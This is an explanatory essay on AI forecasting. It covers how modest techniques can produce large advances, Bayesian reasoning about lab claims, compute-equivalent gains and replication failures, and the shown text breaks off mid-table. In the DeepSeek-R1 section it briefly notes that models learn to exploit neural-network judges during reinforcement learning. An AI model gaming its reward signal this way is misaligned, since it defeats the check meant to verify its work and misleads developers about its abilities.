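# Modest ideas, large advances and lab excitement in AI forecasting

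## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better techniques. Outsiders can follow the spending on computing power fairly well, since data centres are hard to hide. They hear only fragments about new techniques, as when a journalist reports or an employee hints that a lab (a company or team that builds AI models) has made a breakthrough. The technique, as far as anyone can describe it, sounds like a small variation on known work, and the people who have seen the results mostly keep quiet. Reports in November 2023 about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI technique, followed this pattern, as have later rumours. AI forecasters then have to decide what to believe without seeing the experiments.

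The difficulty remains even when a lab describes its technique openly. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method for continual learning, which is a model's ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge or skills after its initial training. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber explains the mechanism in *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. While "awake", the model interacts with users and holds new information in a short-term memory. At intervals it stops taking input and "sleeps". During sleep it moves the new information into newly added modules, which protects what it already knew, and then trains on text it has generated. The ingredients were already familiar: expert modules that switch on only for relevant inputs, small add-on sets of parameters, and training one model on another's outputs. From the description alone, a reader can't tell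 whether the method is a neat recombination of these ingredients or the missing step in solving a long-standing problem.

Other researchers express more confidence. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab to work on the same problem. On a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*), Sutton called catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable" with ideas the two already have.

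### Two reactions

A sceptic who hears such things expects little. Most promising ideas in machine learning achieve little when tested fairly. Slashdot's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*, which summarises a 2020 article in *Science*, describes one subfield where side-by-side tests found no clear gain over ten years. Peer review lets flawed work through, as *Position* (2025) argues in calling for a conference track devoted to refutations. If a technique is close to known work, other people have probably tried something like it already. Lab employees are inclined towards optimism because they have put in months of effort and often have a financial stake. Even a real breakthrough may take effect slowly. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes sudden, broad improvements in algorithms as rare, and adds that engineers must fit a new method to existing hardware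 and infrastructure, which could take many years. The report also says that the evidence is very thin and that nobody can rule such improvements out.

The argument that a large advance could come soon starts from history. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main advances that led to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Several of these take only a sentence or two to explain. The essay then estimates the wait for the next one with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a gap that has already lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives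 even odds of an equally important idea within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% at about five years. The effects would also follow quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent building up scale, and the computers now exist.

Lindy's law is crude because its only input is the time since the last advance, which depends on which advances you count. It does undercut the common inference from "AI still needs a new idea" to "nothing will happen soon". But the essay's estimate is about whether an important idea will turn up somewhere, so it can't be used to judge whether the technique in this week's rumour is that idea.

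### Three questions in one

People arguing about a reported breakthrough tend to run together three questions:

- Can a modest idea have a large effect?
- Is this particular idea one of those?
- What does the lab's excitement show?

"The transformer was simple too" is a decent answer to whether a modest idea can have a large effect, and "labs are always excited" is relevant to how much weight a lab's excitement deserves. Both remarks can be correct whether or not the new technique works, but people use the first to argue that it will and the second to argue that it won't.

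A *modest idea* here is a technique that is short to state and close to existing methods, whatever its effect turns out to be. A *large advance* has to be measured in some unit, and understanding that unit requires some knowledge of how people build these systems.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts text using a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units. Billions of adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the program takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It then compares its prediction with the actual next token and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands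 of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A network's architecture determines which units pass information to which, and by what arithmetic. Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, calculates which other tokens in the passage matter most to each token and draws information from those. Two networks trained with the same data and computing power can end up with different abilities because their architectures differ, which is one reason a change of a few lines of code can matter.

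Pre-training produces a model that continues text plausibly. Developers then refine it in post-training, and much recent progress comes from a post-training method called reinforcement learning. Pre-training always treats what a person wrote as the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answer, some procedure scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score may come from human preferences, which is how developers turned text predictors into polite assistants, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct.

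Reinforcement learning therefore lets a model improve at tasks for which nobody has written a good solution, as long as something can check the result. Developers have used it to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In July 2025, reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Mathematics and programming suit the method because results in those fields are easy to check. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear how far the gains carry over to subjects without easy checks.

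After training, developers usually freeze the weights. The model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but it does not learn that information permanently, which explains the interest in continual learning.

### Measuring an improvement

Computing power, or compute, can be measured by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers have found that performance improves with scale in regular ways, known as scaling laws. If one plots models' prediction error against their training compute, the points fall close to a smooth curve, which developers can extend to guess how well a bigger model will do.

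They can also be used to measure how much an idea helps. Suppose the old method needs 10^24 operations to bring the error down to some level, and a new method reaches the same level with 2 × 10^23. The new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of five, meaning that the old one would need five times as much compute to match it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, taken together, cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over three years that compounds to a factor of between 8 and 216. The total doesn't show whether it came from many small gains or a few big ones.

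A *large advance* is a change that gives at least a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, or that makes possible a kind of task that earlier systems could not do. The second criterion covers changes that a ratio of compute describes badly. For example, language models used to be poor at adding large numbers, but improved sharply, with no change to their weights, once people prompted them to work step by step.

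The size of a gain can also depend on the scale at which it is measured. With some techniques, the old and new methods perform almost equally well at low compute, but the gap between them widens as compute grows. This is a *scale-dependent gain*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that such a technique may look modest in small experiments, so researchers can struggle to recognise its importance before they have committed a great deal of compute. An expectant observer can therefore argue that a lab with very large computers may have seen an effect that a university group cannot reproduce. A sceptic can respond that a lab that has run only small experiments may not know what it has either.

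Most public claims of progress rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make comparison easy, but they can mislead. If the test questions leak into the training data, a model can score well from memory. Even without leaks, a high score often overstates how useful a system will be on messy real work. A benchmark gain also means little without a fair *baseline*, the existing method that the new one is compared with. If the baseline was carelessly tuned, a new technique may beat it without adding anything.

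People disagree about whether AI needs new ideas at all, and this affects how they react to rumours. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the AI news site Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling language models will never lead to human-level AI, and has started a company to pursue a different design. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now has his own company, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the field had left an age of scaling and gone back to an age of research, "just with big computers". People who share that view will pay close attention to news of a technique. Those who expect scaling to be enough have less reason to, though a tenfold compute-equivalent gain would bring their forecast dates forward too.

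### Bayes' rule in odds form

There is a standard way to combine what one believed before with a new piece of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

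A woman loves about one new restaurant in ten, so her prior odds of loving any particular one are 1 to 9. A friend tries a new restaurant and raves about it. This friend raves about 80% of the places the woman would love and 40% of those she would not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80/40, or 2, and the posterior odds are 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. The recommendation nearly doubles the probability that she will love the restaurant, but she probably still won't. If the friend were harder to please and raved about only 5% of the places she would not love, the likelihood ratio would be 16, the posterior odds would be 16 to 9, and the probability would rise to 64%.

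The friend sounds equally pleased in both cases. What differs is how often the friend sounds that way about places that turn out badly.

The three questions correspond to different parts of this calculation. If modest ideas could never have large effects, the prior would be zero, and the posterior would be zero however excited the lab was, because zero times anything is zero. If they sometimes can, the prior depends on how often comparable ideas have worked in the past, their *base rate*. The lab's excitement enters through the likelihood ratio. The posterior is the probability that this particular idea will bring a large advance, and it depends on both the prior and the likelihood ratio.

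### Why both sides can be right

"Nearly all promising ideas fail" and "most large advances come from modest ideas" can both be true, because the first is about how often ideas succeed and the second is about which ideas produce the large advances. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas, of which 900 are modest and 100 are radical. Nine of the modest ideas and one of the radical ones lead to large advances. Then 99% of the ideas fail, as the sceptic says, and nine out of ten large advances come from modest ideas, as the other side says.

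The landmark list in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* fits this picture. It has six entries for about seventy years, in a field that now publishes thousands of papers a year. Readers learn what successes look like but nothing about the failures that looked the same.

In the invented example, modest and radical ideas succeed equally often, one time in a hundred. Learning that an idea is modest therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of its chance of success. Suppose instead that six of the 900 modest ideas and four of the 100 radical ones succeed. Most large advances still come from modest ideas, because researchers try so many of them, but a modest idea now has about a 0.7% chance of success, compared with 4% for a radical one. Hearing that a lab's new technique is a small variation on known work would then be a reason to expect less of it.

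## What single ideas have added to AI performance

A modest idea is short to state and close to existing methods. It may still have been hard to find, taken a lot of effort to get working, or had a large effect. People often assume that a one-sentence idea was easy to find, and that an idea that was easy to find can't matter much.

In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building language models too large and training them on too little text. The remedy is easy to state and takes almost no engineering to apply. But finding it required very expensive experiments, and it makes a big difference only to large models.

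### Gains that change with scale

A single number can describe a compute-equivalent gain only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C.

Suppose an old method reaches some level of error with 10^18 operations, and a new method reaches the same level with 5 × 10^16. The new method needs 20 times fewer operations, so f(10^18) is 20. If f is 20 at every scale, a lab can measure it once in a small experiment and rely on the result for its biggest model. But if f doubles each time C grows tenfold, f(10^16) is 5 and f(10^22) is 320. A university group working at 10^16 operations would then report a useful trick, and a company working at 10^22 would report a revolution,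 even though both measured the same method correctly.

Scaling laws explain how this can happen. A model's error falls towards a floor, which reflects how unpredictable the text itself is, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as a power of compute. If that part is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one, then matching their errors gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

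When α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. When β is larger, the new method's error falls faster, and the gain grows as long as both curves hold.

Recent papers report both gains that stay steady with scale and gains that grow. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new architecture called NESTOR with a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialist modules. The fitted exponents agree to three digits, and the gain stays between 1.13 and 1.29 over four scales, with no trend. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found a larger exponent for networks that start small and gain layers during training. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of reasoning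 and knowledge tasks with about a twentieth of the compute, and the advantage rose with scale. GPT-3 dates from 2020, though, so some of the difference may come from better data and training recipes.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They worked from records of published models, so their estimate doesn't show which ideas were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify those ideas by experiment.

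Researchers began with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributed. In a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | What it affects | Gain over the older one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalising before each layer's main computation, not after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
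| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How far each weight moves at each step | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The arithmetic inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the steps changes during training | Under 1.05 |

None of these gains is close to tenfold, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Four changes separate the modern Transformer from the 2017 design. Multiplying their separately measured gains predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but reversing all four at once made only a 1.33-fold difference. The modern Transformer's measured gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that most language researchers used before 2017, was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold.

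Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run far worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, and a tester would then give the modern engine too much credit. The same caution applies to any lab that multiplies together the gains from its separate improvements.

Small experiments can't test every component well, so the researchers took some figures from other papers: about 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76. A factor of roughly 290 was still unaccounted for.

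**The Transformer.** The researchers found most of the missing factor when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can draw on any earlier token directly. The LSTM's error fell with an exponent of 0.067 and the modern Transformer's with 0.093. With those exponents, the formula above has the gain growing as about C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer close to the 2017 design had an exponent of 0.089, so almost all of the steepening came from the original design rather than later refinements.

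Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, gives a gain of 352 for the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer. The Transformer drew on familiar ideas. Translation systems already used attention alongside step-by-step reading, and the Transformer's designers removed the step-by-step reading.

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of text. DeepMind researchers corrected this two years later. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute but a quarter of the text.

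Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain from the correction by assuming that Chinchilla's scaling law is true. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 at 10^23, and it passes 10 before 10^24. So whether this idea counts as a large advance depends on how much compute the user has. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because exposing it required many large runs.

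A further factor of 2.6 for the improvements that don't depend on scale brings the reconstructed total gain to about 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain. If one change brings a gain of 100 and another a gain of 10, the first gets two-thirds of the credit. By this measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain and the Chinchilla correction for about 16%, together 88%. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the reconstructed total. Data selection, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

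Developers with little compute gained far less. At 10^16 operations, all this algorithmic progress might amount to a factor of 20. In the same study, the improvement from Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip capacity, is a factor of 32 over ten years.

### How firm the reconstruction is

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the conclusion about 2023 depends on extending the fitted lines far beyond that size. Epoch AI's guide *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses the study's first version, objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents might change with scale.

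In the revised version of November 2026, Gundlach and colleagues test how much this matters by making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger. When they kept the error at 10^16 operations at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they fixed a different constant in the equation, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Their central estimate has also changed. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The total varies much more than the ranking, since the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the measured progress in all of these versions.

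The LSTMs may also have been a weak baseline. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Even with perfect measurements, the answer would depend on the reference method. Suppose a lab builds larger and larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without any new ideas. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. The same algorithms would show no improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers, as long as mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale.

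That twofold gain may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger gains from mixture-of-experts, one sevenfold at 10^22 operations and the other twentyfold at 10^20. Their estimates differ, but both papers found that the gain rises with compute. If they are right, mixture-of-experts belongs on the list of large advances.

Better data may deserve more of the credit too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. Based on scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, at 10^19 operations the newest data gave a compute gain of 12.0 over the 2019 data, and the newest recipe gave 3.7 over the 2019 recipe. Together they gave a gain of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which again is less than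 the product of the separate gains, 44. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering of data may help small models more than large ones. They also think the main value of better recipes was to stop large training runs from breaking down, which a compute ratio at small scale doesn't capture.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar spread of gains in 2025, writing that every leading lab regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and occasionally of about 10x. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) cites this remark alongside a small experiment, in which three widely used improvements together gave a 3.5x gain on a model with 165 million parameters. Josephson's team estimated the Transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale.

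Byrnes accepts that the Transformer mattered enormously but guesses that other changes to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018. On this view, Amodei's estimate of about fourfold progress a year probably involves double counting. If a lab buys more chips, finds that they work together less efficiently and then restores the old efficiency, it may count the chips as growth in compute and the restored efficiency as algorithmic progress.

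Byrnes also breaks down one real cost reduction. Nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 for about $73 of computing instead of $43,000, a factor of roughly 600. Byrnes guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the machines and 8 from better data. The split is only a plausibility check, but it illustrates how the total can be this large without any single idea adding a factor of ten.

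### How much compute the discoveries took

If the largest gains appear only at large scale, most discoveries might require enormous computers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) checks this by cataloguing 36 innovations behind the pre-training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimating the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced each one.

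Many of the 36 innovations took surprisingly little computation. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight graphics chips. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than two million times as many. AdamW, the most common method of adjusting a model's weights, took less than half as many operations as the Transformer. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check the result. Some of those nine still required access to thousands of chips for a short time.

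Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been within reach if researchers had been unable to use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But the compute used to develop new innovations, excluding those that needed a negligible amount, has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that appear in the papers, so they omit failed attempts, earlier work and most later tests at scale. They also omit closed labs and post-training. The catalogue doesn't estimate how much each innovation helped, so we can't use it to judge whether the discoveries that took little compute were the important ones.

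The Transformer, one of the two biggest changes, took little compute to discover because it already beat its rivals in 2017, before anyone had built a model large enough to reveal its full advantage. The other, the Chinchilla correction, gave almost no benefit at the scale of the 2017 models. The experiments behind it took about 10^23 operations, roughly 2,600 times as many as the Transformer's, even though the Chinchilla result is easier to explain.

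### Residual connections

Three older results make the four properties easier to see, because each includes scores from before and after the idea was added. Current systems have long since passed all three.

In 2015, image recognition researchers were puzzled that adding layers to a network beyond a certain depth made it worse, even on the images it had trained on. The extra layers could in principle have passed their input through unchanged. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made this easy by adding a shortcut that carries the input x past a block of layers, so that the block outputs F(x) + x. If the best output is the unchanged input, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. The shortcut needs no extra weights and almost no extra computation.

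They tested it on ImageNet, where a network must classify photographs into 1,000 categories:

| Depth | Error without shortcuts | Error with shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Anyone who had tested the shortcuts only at 18 layers would have concluded that they did not improve accuracy. The shortcuts let the team train a 152-layer network, and a group of such networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

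Residual connections are very simple to state and took little work to apply, but the idea was harder to find. Shortcuts had existed for decades, and a second group was working at the same time on "highway networks", whose shortcuts have adjustable gates. Kaiming He and colleagues left out the gates. The size of the effect is difficult to express as a compute-equivalent gain, since their paper doesn't give one. The indirect effect was probably larger than the competition result, because Transformers use the same shortcuts throughout.

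### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) changed only how they prompted the model. They put the words "Let's think step by step" after a question, let the model write out its reasoning, and used a second prompt to extract the answer. The accuracy of a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. Google's largest PaLM model improved by similar amounts.

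The wording mattered. Of 16 phrases that the team tried on MultiArith, all those that encouraged reasoning helped, though "Let's think" alone reached only 57.5%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below using no phrase. The method didn't help with common-sense questions or work in small models.

The advance looks smaller when compared with earlier work on prompting. Jason Wei and colleagues had already found that models reason better when the prompt includes worked examples. With eight such examples, the same model scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, higher than with the phrase. Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples weren't necessary. A 2021 paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had already proposed a similar phrase, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but didn't measure its effect across benchmarks. When Kojima and colleagues tested that phrase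 on MultiArith, the model scored 72.2%.

This idea was easy to state and needed almost no work, yet a close variant had been in print for about a year before anyone measured it. Its effect can't be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain. Without written reasoning, scores on these problems barely rose as models grew, so there may be no realistic amount of compute at which the old way of prompting would do as well. Gundlach and colleagues note that f(C) can be undefined when a method levels off like this. The phrase and the worked examples that preceded it are better described as making it possible for models to solve problems that take several steps, though writing out the reasoning uses more compute on every answer.

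### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Models gained much more from step-by-step reasoning once developers trained them to do it. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024 without publishing the details of its training. A few months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest version, R1-Zero, started from a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The team gave it problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format.

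For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, took each answer's reward, subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore only works with a model that already succeeds some of the time.

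R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final figure as 71.0%, which is what DeepSeek first published.) When the team let the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly went back to check its own steps, although nobody had taught it to.

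Making this work took far more than the short description suggests. GRPO simplified an existing algorithm, but the team also needed a very strong starting model and a system that could generate thousands of long answers at a time. They avoided using a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training. Some of the gain also depended on settings. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 training steps, when the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

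R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese and was often hard to read. To make the finished model, R1, the team added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, another round of training on selected answers, and a second stage of reinforcement learning that covered helpfulness and safety. The language reward slightly lowered performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, barely above R1-Zero, so most of the extra work went into making the model usable.

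Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models achieved a gain of roughly 10 on science and mathematics benchmarks, which would just qualify as a large advance. Nobody has established how the gain changes with scale. Forethought expects it to grow, because small models stop improving sooner and rarely produce a correct answer to reinforce, but it finds no conclusive evidence. DeepSeek found that smaller models improved more by learning from R1's answers than by going through the same reinforcement learning themselves, which also suggests that the gain grows with scale.

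## How often promising ideas fail when tested fairly

Residual connections and the Transformer are famous because they worked. The papers that introduced them reported gains over a baseline, but so did the papers behind many techniques that nobody uses now. To judge a new claim, it helps to know how many reported gains remain when someone else repeats the comparison on equal terms.

### How a false gain arises

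Every training method has settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers must choose beforehand, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Researchers may tune these settings carefully for their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined a recipe from GPT-3 that several papers had used as the baseline for a model with about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast. A new method that added nothing could therefore have appeared to double the training speed against that baseline if its inventors had picked a better learning rate for it.

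Luck can also produce a gain. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, or, when a finished model answers questions, which words it picks. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks. One was the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. The standard deviation of scores across seeds was 5 to 15 points. If two equally good models each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the newer model will score over 7 points higher about one time in six.

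The problem gets worse when researchers try many changes. If they test 19 useless changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test of statistical significance, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. They may then publish only the changes that passed.

Leaked test questions can inflate a score, and so can the milder habit of repeatedly adjusting a method until it does well on one benchmark. The method then suits those questions and does worse on new ones. Finally, a gain may be real in a small model but disappear in a large one.

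### Changes to the Transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, tried to remove most of these problems at once. They rebuilt more than 40 variations on the Transformer in a single codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters. They pre-trained every version on the same web text, with the same hyperparameters in nearly all cases. They then trained each one further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and ran a separate test on translation from English to German.

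Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve results. Those that helped were mostly either small adjustments, such as a different activation function (part of the arithmetic inside each layer), or changes that made the network larger or slower. Several other helpful changes came from people who had worked in the same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on software details that never appear in a paper.

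The team also checked whether coding errors or poor settings could explain the results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also made 25 attempts to improve the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and learns when to stop, by changing its settings. This reduced its error from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

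Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 other changes, most of them newer. Their baseline already included two of the changes that had done well in 2021, SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation. The models had 1.2 billion parameters, and the team scored them by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the baseline with three different seeds to measure how much its score varied by chance.

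| Result compared with the baseline | Number of changes |
| --- | --- |
| Better by more than chance variation | 6 |
| Within chance variation | 7 |
| Worse by more than chance variation | 6 |

Only two of the six improvements remained significant after a correction for testing 19 changes at once. One of these, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters, with all three seeds breaking down at about the same point. The other, Softpick, is a one-line change to attention that gives exactly zero weight to tokens with below-average relevance. It raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%.

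Compute-equivalent gains are usually measured by prediction error, which would have understated some of the failures. With a change called Sigmoid Attention, prediction error was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower.

The results are somewhat less gloomy than the paper's title. The team tried seven of the more promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven finished training and beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though the exact margins are uncertain because the team had only one baseline run at that size. The best was a combination that hadn't clearly beaten the baseline at 1.2 billion, so a strict test at one size can reject something useful. Zhao and colleagues also didn't tune the settings for each change. HyperConnections and AttnRes both did badly, but their inventors report benefits in much larger models, and the Tencent version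 of HyperConnections omitted part of the original design.

### Faster optimisers

Many papers have proposed replacements for AdamW, the standard optimiser (method of adjusting a model's weights), claiming that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using different amounts of training text. In the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping whatever helped, repeating this until no further change helped. They used those results to choose settings for the larger models.

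No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole tables of weights together, whereas AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Their speedup was largest in the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved benchmark results. The Transformer's gain grew with scale, but these results show that an observer can't assume a small gain in a small experiment will do the same.

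The claim that an optimiser called Sophia gave a twofold speed-up failed for an obscure reason. Its developers had properly tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below half a billion parameters. Soap's developers, by contrast, had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed 1.4-fold speed-up was among the closest to what the retest found.

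The new optimisers can still be useful. Wen and colleagues extend the trend to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on fairly little text. Yet the developers of Kimi K2, a leading Chinese model, chose a variant of Muon. Muon's advantage shrank with model size but grew with the amount of text, so it may still help a model trained on a great deal of text. Another group that compared optimisers at about the same time ranked Muon lower, apparently because the group's tests processed less text at each step.

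### Recipes for reasoning models

After DeepSeek published its method for training R1, many groups tried to improve on it, often starting from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Each group applied its own version of reinforcement learning and reported higher scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the resulting models on the same hardware and software, using the best settings for each model and ten random seeds for the AIME. The table gives average accuracy for R1-Distill and four models trained from it.

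| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
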